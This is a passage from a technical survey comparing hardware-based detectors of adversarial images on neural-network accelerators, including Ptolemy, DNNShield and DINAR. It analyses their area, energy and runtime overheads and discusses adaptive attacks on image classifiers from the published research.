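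On AlexNet, even the slow variant, BwCu, takes only 1.1x the baseline time and energy when it inspects just the last three layers, with virtually the same accuracy as when it inspects all eight. Qiu and colleagues had found the same cut-off for most attacks, and noted that AlexNet's last three layers are its fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. ResNet18 has only one such layer. Gan and colleagues say that it follows similar trends but give no figures, so the saving there is uncertain. For FwAb, inspecting fewer layers lowers energy by 8.4% but leaves the running time unchanged, because the skipped work already ran in parallel with other work.

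### The added hardware

Gan and colleagues designed the circuits for a 15-nanometre process and fed the resulting area and power estimates into a simulator, so none of these figures come from a manufactured chip. The 5.2% of added area breaks down as follows:

| Addition | Area relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Memory, 96 kilobytes in total | 3.9% |
| Sorting, merging and other logic | 0.9% |
| Comparators and storage paths in the 400 MAC units | 0.4% |

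Memory makes up three quarters of the addition. It would make up more if the chip stored every product for the cumulative variants, but the chip instead recomputes the products for only the neurons identified as important. This step uses one row of the array, or 20 of the 400 MAC units. Cumulative thresholds still need 12.8 megabytes of extra off-chip memory for AlexNet, compared with 1.6 megabytes for absolute thresholds.

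The sorting logic is small, but its sort units use a third of the design's total power when BwCu runs. Adding more sort units barely helps because memory access limits their speed. Lengthening the merge tree, the circuit that combines sorted pieces into one list, works better. A 16-input tree cut BwCu's running time on AlexNet from 31.0x to 12.3x with almost no change in power, though that is not much better than the 15.4x that Gan and colleagues report for a pure software version. A chip built only for the absolute-threshold variants could omit the sort units.

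The overheads also change with the accelerator underneath. Gan and colleagues repeated the AlexNet test of FwAb on two modified designs:

| Accelerator | Added area | Added time | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MAC units, 16-bit | 5.2% | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| 400 MAC units, 8-bit | 5.5% | 2.1% | 33.0% |
| 1,024 MAC units, 16-bit | 6.4% | 4.4% | 16.4% |

The paper describes the 8-bit results as comparable with the original ones, but the energy overhead doubled to 33%. This is probably because multiplying shorter numbers takes less energy while the path still has one bit per neuron, so extraction accounts for a larger share of the total. Since many accelerators now use 8 bits or fewer, the 33% figure may be the more relevant one. The larger array doubles the time overhead instead, presumably because each layer finishes sooner and hides less of the extraction time.

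### Accuracy and the adaptive attack

On AlexNet, BwCu reached an average AUC of 0.94 across five common attacks. Raising θ does not steadily increase the AUC. At θ = 0.1, the AUC was 0.86 and the running time was 4.7x. At θ = 0.9, the running time rose to 25.7x, but the AUC was 0.91, still below 0.94, because larger paths overlap more between classes.

FwAb is less accurate. Gan's dissertation, *Improving Fault Tolerance of Computing Systems for Autonomous Machines* (2023), reports an AUC of 0.9 for it, alongside the 2.1% of extra latency. BwCu limited to three layers therefore looks like the better choice for AlexNet, since its AUC is about 0.03 higher, with an extra 8% of running time and roughly the same energy use.

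On ResNet18, the slower variants score little better than the faster ones. All four scored 0.14 to 0.16 above an older path-based detector, so they differ by at most 0.02. BwCu's running time is 195.4x, compared with 2.1x for FwAb.

These results come from attackers who didn't know about the detector. Gan and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. An attacker would ideally search for a small change δ that gives the image the same path as a normal image of another class. But a path consists of bits, which jump between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient to follow. They therefore had the attack imitate the underlying values instead. It picks a normal image *x<sub>t</sub>* from another class and minimizes

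$$\sum_i \lVert z_i(x+\delta)-z_i(x_t)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the list of values in layer *i*. It tries five such images from different classes and keeps the result with the lowest total.

Every attack changed the classifier's answer, but the detector caught most of them. Detection became harder as the attack imitated more layers. When the attack imitated only the last three layers, its images were easier to detect than those from ordinary attacks, but they were harder to detect when it imitated all eight. The charts in Gan's dissertation suggest an average detection accuracy between 0.8 and 0.9 on the adaptive images.

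A determined attacker could probably build a stronger attack. Matching every value in the network is enough to match the path, but it isn't necessary, and the extra constraints add distortion. The average squared change per pixel was 0.007. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of about 0.08, more than twice the limit of 8/255 (0.03) that Moitra and colleagues set for most of their test attacks. An attack aimed only at the neurons that determine the path might need less distortion and escape detection more often. Gan and colleagues tried a limited search for images with exactly the right path, but it distorted the images beyond recognition. They left better searches to future work.

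### Stopping at a sensitive layer

*Ptolemy* always runs the classifier to completion. A detector attached to an early layer can instead stop the calculation as soon as it flags an image, which saves the energy of the remaining layers. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021) presents such a detector, a small network of two fully connected layers that reads the values of a single classifier layer and labels them normal or adversarial.

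Earlier designers found the best layer by trying several. Sterneck and colleagues choose it with a measure they call adversarial noise sensitivity. For layer *l* it is the size of the change in the layer's values when an adversarial image replaces the original:

$$\text{ANS}_l=\lVert a^l_{\text{adv}}-a^l\rVert_2 .$$

In VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, sensitivity peaked at layers 4 and 7 for attacks of different kinds and strengths. A detector after layer 7 worked better than one after layer 15, where sensitivity was low, and it also lets the chip stop sooner. Sensitivity is only a guide, because layers 18 to 20 also scored high but removing neurons from them hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. For ResNet18, Sterneck and colleagues placed the detector after layer 5.

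ResNet18 lost accuracy when its numbers were shorter than 12 bits, but the detector worked just as well with 1-bit numbers as with longer ones. Compared with using 16 bits for both, a 12-bit classifier with a 1-bit detector used 17% less energy for multiplication and addition on ResNet18 and 20% less on VGG19. Most of that saving comes from shortening the classifier's numbers, which a designer could do without adding a detector, so the fair baseline is a 12-bit classifier alone.

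Sterneck and colleagues use that baseline for their main comparison, an estimate for a 45-nanometre chip that multiplies the number of operations and memory accesses by the energy of each. These are the results for ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 test images, with the two kinds of energy added together:

| Configuration | MAC energy | Memory energy | Total | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 6.93 J | 3.43 J | 10.36 J | 1.00x |
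| Detector, no adversarial images | 6.97 J | 3.93 J | 10.90 J | 1.05x |
| Detector, 1% adversarial | 6.92 J | 3.90 J | 10.82 J | 1.04x |
| Detector, 99% adversarial | 2.25 J | 0.65 J | 2.90 J | 0.28x |

The MAC column alone suggests that the detector pays for itself when just 1% of the images are adversarial. Memory reverses that result, because the detector makes about ten times as many memory accesses as multiplications. To find the break-even point, let *r* be the detector's energy as a share of the baseline, *f* the share that the classifier uses before the detector's position, and *q* the share of images that the detector flags. Then

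$$\frac{E}{E_{\text{baseline}}}=1+r-q(1-f),\qquad q_{\text{break-even}}=\frac{r}{1-f}.$$

The figures in the table give *r* = 0.052 and 1 − *f* = 0.78, so the detector saves energy only if it stops more than 6.7% of all images. For VGG19 the break-even share is about 8%. In the accelerator's most efficient mode, which lowers voltage and clock frequency when numbers have few bits, the break-even share for ResNet18 rises to almost 9%, because multiplication then takes less energy and the detector's memory accesses make up a larger share of the total.

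Stopping saves the full amount only if the next layer waits for the detector's result, which delays every normal image. Because each layer of the accelerator has its own circuits, dropping an image leaves the later circuits idle but doesn't let the chip process the next image any sooner. The estimate leaves out the static power that those idle circuits still draw.

Moitra and colleagues measured the twenty-fivefold energy saving of their standalone detector against this one, which is attached to the classifier. They counted the classifier layers that run before the attached detector, which is reasonable for a camera that would otherwise run none of them. On a chip that runs the classifier anyway, those layers are part of the baseline, and the attached detector adds only about 5%.

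The energy estimate assumes that the detector catches every adversarial image and never flags a normal one. Sterneck and colleagues measured an AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. When the attacker could also alter the values that the detector reads, the AUC fell to almost 0 for weak attacks, meaning that the detector scored normal images as more likely to be adversarial than the adversarial ones. *DetectX* (2021), a later paper, cites this weakness as a reason to detect attacks from electrical current instead. Training the original detector on attacks that alter the values it reads raised the AUC above 0.97 in most tests, provided that the training attacks were weak. Altering values inside the chip is also much harder than submitting a manipulated image.

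The detector can also fail when the attacker has no such access. For CIFAR-100, Sterneck and colleagues created adversarial images with a substitute network, as a black-box attacker would, and tested them on ResNet18. The AUC was between 0 and 0.36. The detector missed about a quarter of the adversarial images and flagged nearly all the normal ones. Under the energy formula, such a detector would appear to save most of the classifier's energy, because each false alarm also stops the calculation early.

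## What does it cost to run the network again with noise?

A chip can also detect adversarial images by running the classifier a second time with deliberate errors and comparing the two answers. Normal images get nearly the same answer both times, while adversarial images usually don't. The chip doesn't need a separate detector network or a record of which neurons an image activates. But the second run can take as long as the first, so most of the engineering goes into shortening it.

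*HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version of this design, which took 1.6 times the baseline running time on the image classifier ResNet50 and 1.99 times on VGG16. Their later paper, *DNNShield*, keeps the method, describes the circuits more fully and adds figures for area and power. It reports the same detection rates, so the two papers provide only one test of how well the method detects attacks.

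### Comparing two answers

The first pass is an ordinary one and produces a list of probabilities *p*, one for each class. In the second pass the chip ignores some of the network's weights, which gives a slightly different list *p̃*. The detector measures the L1 distance between the two, meaning the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D=\sum_i |p_i-\tilde p_i| .$$

*D* is 0 if the lists are identical. It can't exceed 2, because each list sums to 1. Here is an invented example with three classes:

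| | Cat | Dog | Fox | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image, first pass | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Normal image, noisy pass | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial image, first pass | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | |
| Adversarial image, noisy pass | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The predicted class is "cat" in all four rows, so a detector that compared only predicted classes would miss the attack. The L1 distance reveals it because the probabilities changed a lot.

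The usual explanation is that adversarial images occupy small pockets of the input space where normal images are rare, so a small calculation error easily moves them out. Samavatian and colleagues tested this on VGG16 with 1,000 normal photographs and 1,000 adversarial ones from ten attacks or attack variants, running each image eight times with different noise. The distance was consistently larger for the adversarial images at the same noise level and confidence.

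### Scaling the noise to the confidence

The right amount of noise depends on the image. A little noise exposes a weak adversarial image but not a high-confidence one, and enough noise to disturb the high-confidence image also disturbs normal images the network was unsure about. When Samavatian and colleagues added errors directly to VGG16's intermediate values, fixed error rates below 50% detected very few attacks. A rate of 100% detected most attacks but also flagged 80% of normal images.

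They solve this by using the first pass to set the noise for the second. They measure confidence as the number of standard deviations by which the largest raw output score exceeds the average. One adversarial image in their paper has a confidence of 4.18, and a stronger version of the same image reaches 12. The chip drops more weights when confidence is higher. Normal images with high confidence can tolerate this noise, and those with low confidence get only a little.

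In support, they cite a formula by Cohen and colleagues for the size of the disturbance that a classifier can tolerate under random noise:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(P_1)-\Phi^{-1}(P_2)\Big).$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *R* is about 1.46σ when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, and 0.39σ when they are 0.6 and 0.3, which fits the idea that confident answers tolerate more noise. However, the formula applies to Gaussian noise added to the image, with probabilities measured under that noise. *DNNShield* drops weights instead and takes its confidence from a pass without noise, so the formula guarantees nothing about this detector.

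Which weights the chip drops matters as much as how many. Dropping weights purely at random led to false alarms on more than 90% of normal images, because some of the dropped weights were large. Samavatian and colleagues therefore drop the smallest weights first within each filter, which is the set of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output. The software chooses at random how many weights to drop from each filter, up to a limit set by the confidence.

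For example, a filter might have the eight weights 0.02, −0.40, 0.05, 0.31, −0.08, 0.12, 0.60 and −0.01. If the software drops the three with the smallest absolute values, the filter loses 0.02, 0.05 and −0.01, which make up 5% of its total absolute weight. Three weights picked at random would make up 37.5% on average.

An attacker who knows the network can work out the order in which each filter loses its weights, but not how many it will lose on a given run. VGG16 has more than 4,000 filters, each with its own random draw, so the number of possible combinations is enormous.

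### Four thresholds

A single noisy pass doesn't always give a clear result, so the detector can run more. It uses four thresholds, in ascending order *t*′<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and *t*′<sub>2</sub>. About 80% of normal images fall below *t*′<sub>1</sub>, and about 80% of adversarial images fall above *t*′<sub>2</sub>.

After the first noisy pass, the detector accepts the image if *D* is below *t*′<sub>1</sub> and flags it if *D* is above *t*′<sub>2</sub>. Otherwise the chip runs another noisy pass with fresh random draws and averages the distances. The detector then compares the average with the inner thresholds, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, which leave a narrower undecided range, and it uses these for any later passes too. Suppose *t*′<sub>1</sub> is 0.3, *t*<sub>1</sub> is 0.6, *t*<sub>2</sub> is 0.8 and *t*′<sub>2</sub> is 1.3. An image with a distance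 of 0.5 is undecided at first, but if the next pass gives 0.6, the average of 0.55 is below *t*<sub>1</sub> and the detector accepts the image.

The chip repeats this up to a maximum of four or eight passes, depending on the experiment, and accepts any image that is still undecided. Accepting undecided images keeps false alarms down, but an attacker then only has to keep the average between *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> until the passes run out.

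One noisy pass was enough for more than 80% of normal images, and fewer than 10% needed more than two. The share of attacks that escaped detection fell sharply over the first one or two noisy passes and then hardly changed, so a limit of two passes might barely reduce detection.

### Detection rates and adaptive attacks

The main test covered 14 attack settings, all variants of the Carlini-Wagner attack or of EAD, a related attack that also limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Samavatian and colleagues report average detection rates of 86% for VGG16 and 88% for ResNet50, with a false positive rate of 6% for both. Plain averages of the 14 listed rates are higher, about 90% and 94%, so the published averages probably weight the attacks unequally. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, only about one alarm in eight would be correct at the published ResNet50 rates.

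Feature squeezing, retrained on the same images, detected 55% of attacks on VGG16 and 79% on ResNet50, with false positive rates of 6% and 3%. It fell behind the noisy passes mainly on high-confidence attacks. In one EAD setting on VGG16, feature squeezing detected 4% of attacks and the noisy passes detected 93%. Feature squeezing did better than the noisy passes against attacks that minimize the number of changed pixels, detecting 100% in a setting where the noisy passes detected 67%. The averages therefore depend heavily on how many high-confidence attacks the test includes.

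Samavatian and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. It works like the one against *Ptolemy*, but it imitates a normal image's output probabilities instead of its intermediate values. In slightly changed notation, it searches for an image *x*′ that minimizes

$$c\,f(x',t)+\beta\,\lVert p(x')-p(x_t)\rVert_1+\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is a normal image from the wrong class *t*, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original image, *f* measures how far the network is from answering *t*, and *c* and β set the balance between the terms. A larger β makes the attack imitate the normal image's probabilities more closely. In the table, distortion is the Euclidean length of the change to the image, and success means fooling the unprotected classifier.

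| β | VGG16 success | VGG16 distortion | VGG16 detected | ResNet50 success | ResNet50 distortion | ResNet50 detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 3.91 | 99% | 100% | 2.71 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 2.48 | 99% | 100% | 1.42 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10.14 | 95% | 100% | 8.45 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 41.58 | 81% | 31% | 46.99 | 39% |

At the highest β, the detector misses 61% of the successful attacks on ResNet50. But only 31% of attempts succeed, so about 19% of all attempts get past both the classifier and the detector, and the changes are plainly visible. The row above is more worrying for ResNet50 because 16% of attempts get past both with a distortion of 8.45, less than the 9.22 of an ordinary high-confidence attack in the main test.

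In the first three rows, the detector catches at least 95% of the adaptive attacks on VGG16, compared with an average of 86% for attacks designed without knowledge of it. An attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this adaptive attack probably had the wrong objective. It makes the first-pass probabilities resemble those of a normal image, but the detector measures how much the probabilities change between passes.

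A more direct attack averages over many random draws of the noise while it searches for an adversarial image. Samavatian and colleagues report that this attack didn't converge when the noise varied with confidence and that it also failed with fixed noise, but they give no figures or settings for it. The lack of convergence may mean that the defense is strong or that the attack needed better tuning.

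### Skipping the dropped weights

A multiplication by a dropped weight contributes nothing, so skipping it saves time if the MAC unit can do other useful work instead. Many accelerators already do this for networks from which the developer has permanently removed weights. Because the gaps are known in advance, software can pack the remaining weights tightly in memory before the chip goes into use and record which input each one needs. *TensorDash* (Mahmoud, Edo and colleagues, 2020) describes several designs of this kind. These designs don't suit random dropping, because the gaps change with every noisy pass and the weights would have to be repacked each time.

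*DNNShield* splits the work between software and hardware. Before use, the software stores a table of thresholds for each filter, one for each possible share of dropped weights. At runtime, it draws a random share for each filter, looks up the matching threshold and drops every weight below it. It also writes a bit mask, in which a 1 marks a weight that is still active. The chip loads only the active weights. With 8-bit weights, the mask adds one bit per weight and each dropped weight saves eight bits, so memory traffic falls once a pass drops more than an eighth of the weights.

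Each active weight must still be matched with the right input. In an ordinary array, several filters receive the same input at once. If two of four filters have dropped the weight for input *I*<sub>0</sub>, two MAC units sit idle for that cycle. Samavatian and colleagues place a multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several signals, in front of each MAC unit and keep the next input, *I*<sub>1</sub>, ready in a small buffer. The two idle units then multiply *I*<sub>1</sub> while the others multiply *I*<sub>0</sub>. If the other two filters have dropped their weights for *I*<sub>1</sub>, the chip finishes both inputs in one cycle and loads the next two. In their illustration, this raises the throughput of four MAC units from 2 to 3.5 multiplications per cycle. A logic unit derives the multiplexer settings from the bit mask during the pass.

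Samavatian and colleagues adapted the look-ahead from a circuit that Mahmoud and colleagues designed for training networks. During training, the zeros are in the intermediate values and move with every input, so the hardware can't rely on a fixed pattern there either. The original circuit also lets a multiplier take work from its neighbors, and a hardware scheduler ensures that no two multipliers take the same pair of values. Samavatian and colleagues simplified the circuit by balancing the work in software instead.

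This balancing is necessary because filters that run as a group all have to wait for the slowest. Suppose a chip processes four filters at a time, one weight per filter per cycle, and has to run eight filters with 90, 85, 80, 75, 40, 35, 30 and 25 active weights. If the two largest filters are in different groups, the groups take 90 and 85 cycles, or 175 in total. If the four largest filters run together and then the four smallest, the groups take 90 and 40 cycles, or 130. *DNNShield* therefore groups filters with similar numbers of active weights. In Mahmoud and colleagues' own design, the average speed-up fell from 2.1 times to 1.72 times as the number of rows that had to wait for each other rose from 1 to 16.

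Buffer size also limits the speedup from look-ahead. With randomly placed zeros, Mahmoud and colleagues' circuit ran 1.1 times as fast when 10% of the values were zero, close to the ideal of 1.11. At 90% zeros, it ran only 2.95 times as fast, compared with an ideal of 10, because its buffer holds three rows of values and it can get through at most three rows per cycle.

### Area and power on the FPGA

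Samavatian and colleagues built their prototype on Xilinx's *CHaiDNN*, an open accelerator design that calculates with 6-bit or 8-bit numbers, and ran it on a Zynq UltraScale+ FPGA with a built-in Arm processor. They report these figures (the percentages here are recalculated from the counts):

| | Baseline | With defense | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 158,060 | 159,381 | 0.8% |
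| Flip-flops | 112,501 | 113,630 | 1.0% |
| Memory blocks (BRAM) | 202.5 | 204 | 0.7% |
| Large memory blocks (URAM) | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| Multiplier blocks | 696 | 696 | 0% |
| Static power | 0.721 W | 0.726 W | 0.7% |
| Dynamic power | 5.567 W | 5.822 W | 4.6% |
| Total power | 6.288 W | 6.548 W | 4.1% |

The text of the paper gives higher bounds than its table. The introduction puts the overhead below 2.65% for area and below 5.1% for power, and the results section states that resource use rises by at most 2.56%. The first two bounds appear to be sums of the paper's own rounded percentages. Those for memory blocks (0.75%), flip-flops (1.1%) and lookup tables (0.8%) add up to 2.65%, and those for static power (0.6%) and dynamic power (4.5%) add up to 5.1%. Such sums have no physical meaning, because the percentages are of different quantities. The figure of 2.56% may be 2.65% with two digits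 swapped. The counts in the table are more reliable, and they show an overhead of about 1% for each type of part and 4% for power.

Even so, the 1,321 added lookup tables are surprisingly few, at about two for each multiplier block. Selecting between two 8-bit inputs normally takes about four, and the count must also cover the mask logic and the circuit that calculates *D*. Processing elements in the same column share their multiplexer control signals and may also share some of the multiplexers. The more flexible circuit of Mahmoud and colleagues adds 9% to the area of the computing logic and 2% to its power in a 65-nanometre process, or 13% and 5% with 16-bit numbers. Their baseline uses larger multipliers than an 8-bit accelerator, which lowers these percentages. On an 8-bit ASIC, a look-ahead circuit as flexible as theirs would probably add well over 1% to the area of the computing logic.

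### Runtime

A simple formula shows where the prototype's runtimes of 1.53x on ResNet50 and 2x on VGG16 come from. (On a GPU, the same method takes 15 to 25 times as long as the undefended network.) Let *n* be the average number of noisy passes per image and *g* the share of time that a noisy pass saves compared with a normal one. Ignoring the short calculation of *D*, the total runtime relative to the baseline is

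$$T=1+n(1-g).$$

Samavatian and colleagues do not report *n* or *g*. They state only that hardware support for sparsification "reduces overhead by 15% and 30%" compared with the same defense without it, and they don't say which figure belongs to which network. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to the extra time or to the total. If they refer to the extra time, they are equal to *g*. If they refer to the total, the runtime without sparse hardware would be 1 + *n*, which gives *n* first and then *g*. The table works out both readings for both networks:

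| Reading | ResNet50 (1.53x) | VGG16 (2x) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% off the extra time | *n* = 0.62 | *n* = 1.18 |
| 30% off the extra time | *n* = 0.76 | *n* = 1.43 |
| 15% off the total time | *n* = 0.80 | *n* = 1.35, *g* = 0.26 |
| 30% off the total time | *n* = 1.19, *g* = 0.55 | *n* = 1.86, *g* = 0.46 |

Every image gets at least one noisy pass, so *n* must be at least 1. For ResNet50, only the last row meets this condition. The 15% figure would then be for VGG16, with *n* = 1.35. Both values of *n* fit the reported pass counts. If 80% of images need one noisy pass, 10% need two and the rest need the maximum of four, the average is 1.4. VGG16 also has the wider spread of distances, so more of its images should need another pass.

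However, dropped weights alone don't easily explain a *g* of 0.55. If each filter loses a share drawn evenly between zero and the limit, the average loss is half the limit, so even a limit of 100% would save only half the multiplications. Rounding to 8 bits may already have turned some of the small weights into zeros, which the chip would also skip. *DNNShield* also contains control logic for reusing partial results from one pass in the next, which the paper mentions but doesn't explain.

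Reuse could save a lot of time. Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, built an accelerator that runs a network many times while randomly switching off parts of its layers' outputs, in order to measure how uncertain the network is. Repeating the whole network *S* times takes *S* times as long. They therefore add randomness only to the last layers, store the values that enter those layers, and repeat only the part that follows. If a share *a* of the running time comes before the first noisy layer, the formula for a noisy detector with the same arrangement becomes

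$$T=1+n(1-a)(1-g).$$

With noise only in the second half of the network, one noisy pass would bring the total to 1.5x even if the chip skipped no weights. Fan and colleagues ran all the layers of a reduced VGG-11 network 100 times in 57.32 milliseconds, or 0.57 milliseconds per pass. With randomness in the last layer only, three repetitions also took 0.57 milliseconds in total, so the two extra ones added almost no time. But on images of pure noise, where the network's answers should be very uncertain, their entropy (a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes) was only 1.38 instead of 1.97. The smaller number of repetitions may explain some of the difference. A detector that added noise only to the last layers might similarly miss more attacks.

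The baseline accelerator may be another reason VGG16 gains less than ResNet50. According to Xilinx, it runs fully connected layers on the processor instead of the FPGA's own circuits. The multiplexers can't speed up these layers. An 8-bit AlexNet processes 390 images a second without its fully connected layers and 10 with them. VGG16 ends in three such layers, which contain most of its weights, while ResNet50 has a single small one. Samavatian and colleagues don't specify whether the VGG16 runtime includes these layers.

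Sparsification can shorten the extra pass but can't bring this design's runtime down to the baseline. Every image needs at least one noisy pass, which takes some time, so *T* is always greater than 1. If look-ahead makes that pass at most three times as fast, *T* can't fall below 1.33 unless the chip also reuses results. The first pass can't be shortened in the same way, because it has to use all the weights to serve as the reference. A runtime below 1x would require a design that drops weights in its only pass. Other detectors try to avoid the repeated pass. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for instance, looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network and aims to add as little overhead as possible.

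### Energy and the slowest images

The power table doesn't separate normal passes from noisy ones. If the chip draws the same power in both, multiplying each runtime by the 4.1% increase in power gives the energy per image:

| | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 1.53x | 2.00x |
| Energy per image | 1.59x | 2.08x |
| Energy-delay product | 2.44x | 4.17x |

For VGG16, the added circuits account for 8 percentage points of the increase in energy and the repeated passes for the other 100. Assuming equal power could overestimate or underestimate the energy of a noisy pass, because the pass reads fewer weights from memory, which lowers power, but keeps the MAC units busier, which raises it. The Arm processor generates the random numbers and prepares the masks for every noisy pass, and the paper doesn't specify whether the power figures include this work.

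These are averages, and some images take much longer. With the values of *n* and *g* from the only consistent reading, each noisy pass takes about 0.45 of the baseline time on ResNet50 and 0.74 on VGG16. An image that stays undecided to the end would then have these runtimes:

| Maximum noisy passes | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45x | 1.74x |
| 2 | 1.89x | 2.48x |
| 4 | 2.79x | 3.96x |
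| 8 | 4.58x | 6.91x |

A car or robot that must react within a fixed time has to allow for the slowest image, not the average one. An attacker could also submit images that need many passes to slow the system down. The designer can lower the maximum number of passes, which should reduce accuracy only slightly because most of the improvement in detection comes from the first two.

A second accelerator for the noisy passes would restore most of the lost throughput at roughly double the area, but each verdict would still take as long. The noisy pass can't begin until the first pass finishes, because the number of weights to drop depends on the confidence of the first answer.

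## What does noise cost to generate, and can it save energy?

Samavatian and colleagues' detector is slow because it runs the network at least twice. A chip can avoid the extra run by adding noise to a single run and using the noisy answer directly. The designer hopes the noise will disrupt the adversarial change without affecting how normal images are classified. The overhead depends mainly on where the noise comes from. A circuit that generates random numbers takes up area and uses energy. But noise can also come from simplified multipliers, rounding or a supply voltage that is too low for the clock speed, all of which can use less energy than exact calculation.

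### Random number generators

A true random number generator measures an unpredictable physical process, such as electrical noise. A pseudorandom generator calculates a long sequence from a starting value, and anyone who knows that value and the method can repeat the sequence. Both normally produce uniform random bits, but many defenses need Gaussian noise, in which small values are more common than large ones.

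Ganesan, Karyofyllis and colleagues (2023), in *DINAR*, measured what the conversion costs. They built a circuit for the Box-Muller transform, which turns two uniform numbers between 0 and 1, *U*<sub>0</sub> and *U*<sub>1</sub>, into two Gaussian ones:

$$G_0=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln U_0}\,\sin(2\pi U_1),\qquad G_1=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln U_0}\,\cos(2\pi U_1).$$

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. With σ = 1, *U*<sub>0</sub> = 0.5 and *U*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, the results are 0.69 and 0.95. The circuit uses lookup tables for the logarithm, square root, sine and cosine, and delivers one noise value per clock cycle. For 16-bit values, it needs 64 random bits per cycle. The secure generator that Ganesan and colleagues chose supplies 47 bits per cycle at their 200 MHz clock frequency, so they needed two.

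This hardware added 9.38% to the area and an average of 8.15% to the energy of a small accelerator with a 16 by 16 array, in a 65-nanometre process. Generating one value per cycle is also too slow for a defense that adds noise to every multiplication. The circuit would take 3.6 seconds per image to generate noise for AlexNet's 724 million MACs.

*DINAR* stores precomputed Gaussian noise in off-chip memory with the network's weights, instead of generating it on the chip. About half a million noise values take up 1 megabyte. The chip needs only a uniform random number generator to pick addresses from the stored list, plus a little logic in the memory controller. It fetches the noise while the previous layer is running, which keeps the added latency to 0.49%.

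The main use that Ganesan and colleagues have in mind is differential privacy, a way of training networks in which added noise hides the contribution of any one person's data. Their headline figures of 23 times less area and 40 times less energy come from this case. They also tested a defense against adversarial examples, called Weight Covariance Alignment, which adds noise only before the last layer. These are the overheads for both:

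| Use | Noise source | Added area | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Generated on the chip | 9.38% | 8.15% |
| Private training | Stored list | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial defense | Generated on the chip | 8.05% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial defense | Stored list | 0.26% | under 0.1% |

The headline figures are ratios between overheads, not whole chips. For private training, a chip with a stored list is about 8% smaller and uses about 7% less energy than one with an on-chip generator. For the adversarial defense, the generator can stay off until the last layer, so it uses hardly any energy, and *DINAR*'s benefit is almost entirely in area.

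A stored list can also be too short. Ganesan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed the same with as few as 128 stored sets of noise values, but an attacker who obtained such a list could calculate the average effect of all 128 sets by repeating only the last layer. Ganesan and colleagues tested the defense with the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and don't report an attack of this kind. A longer list needs little memory, since 2,048 sets of 32 values take 64 kilobytes.

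### Multipliers that make mistakes

In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) generated noise by replacing the exact multipliers in a network's convolutional layers with simpler ones that often give slightly wrong products.

Guesmi and colleagues' networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. Multiplying the mantissas uses 81% of a multiplier's power. The researchers simplified only the mantissa multiplication, because an error in the exponent can change a product drastically.

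A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies one number by each bit of the other and adds up the shifted results with small circuits called full adders. A full adder takes two bits, *A* and *B*, and a carry bit, *C*, and outputs their total as a two-digit binary number. The replacement, called AMA5, does no adding at all. It passes *B* through as the lower digit and *A* as the upper digit, which is worth 2, so its error is

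$$(2A+B)-(A+B+C)=A-C.$$

The output is therefore correct in four of the eight possible cases. It is too high by 1 when *A* is 1 and *C* is 0, and too low by 1 when *A* is 0 and *C* is 1. A full multiplier contains hundreds of these adders, and their errors combine in complicated ways.

Guesmi and colleagues tested the multiplier on 100 million random pairs of numbers between −1 and 1. The products were too large in absolute value in 96% of cases, and the errors grew with the size of the numbers. The average relative error was 33%. But accuracy fell only from 97.93% to 97.67% on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and from 81% to 80% on AlexNet with CIFAR-10. Guesmi and colleagues suggest that the errors do little harm because they further increase a filter's largest outputs, which occur where the image matches the filter's pattern.

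These are the energy and delay of the multipliers in a 45-nanometre circuit simulation:

| Multiplier | Energy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 32-bit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Approximate, 32-bit | 0.487 | 0.29 |
| Exact, bfloat16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format but only 7 mantissa bits. It saves more energy than the approximate multiplier and caused no loss of accuracy in these tests, but it gave no protection against attacks. Replacing a bfloat16 multiplier with the approximate one as a defense therefore increases multiplier energy by 22%. The increase would probably be larger for the many accelerators that use 8-bit integers, which need even simpler multipliers.

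The saving also applies only to the multipliers. If they use a share *m* of the accelerator's energy, the total becomes

$$\frac{E}{E_{\text{baseline}}}=1-0.513\,m,$$

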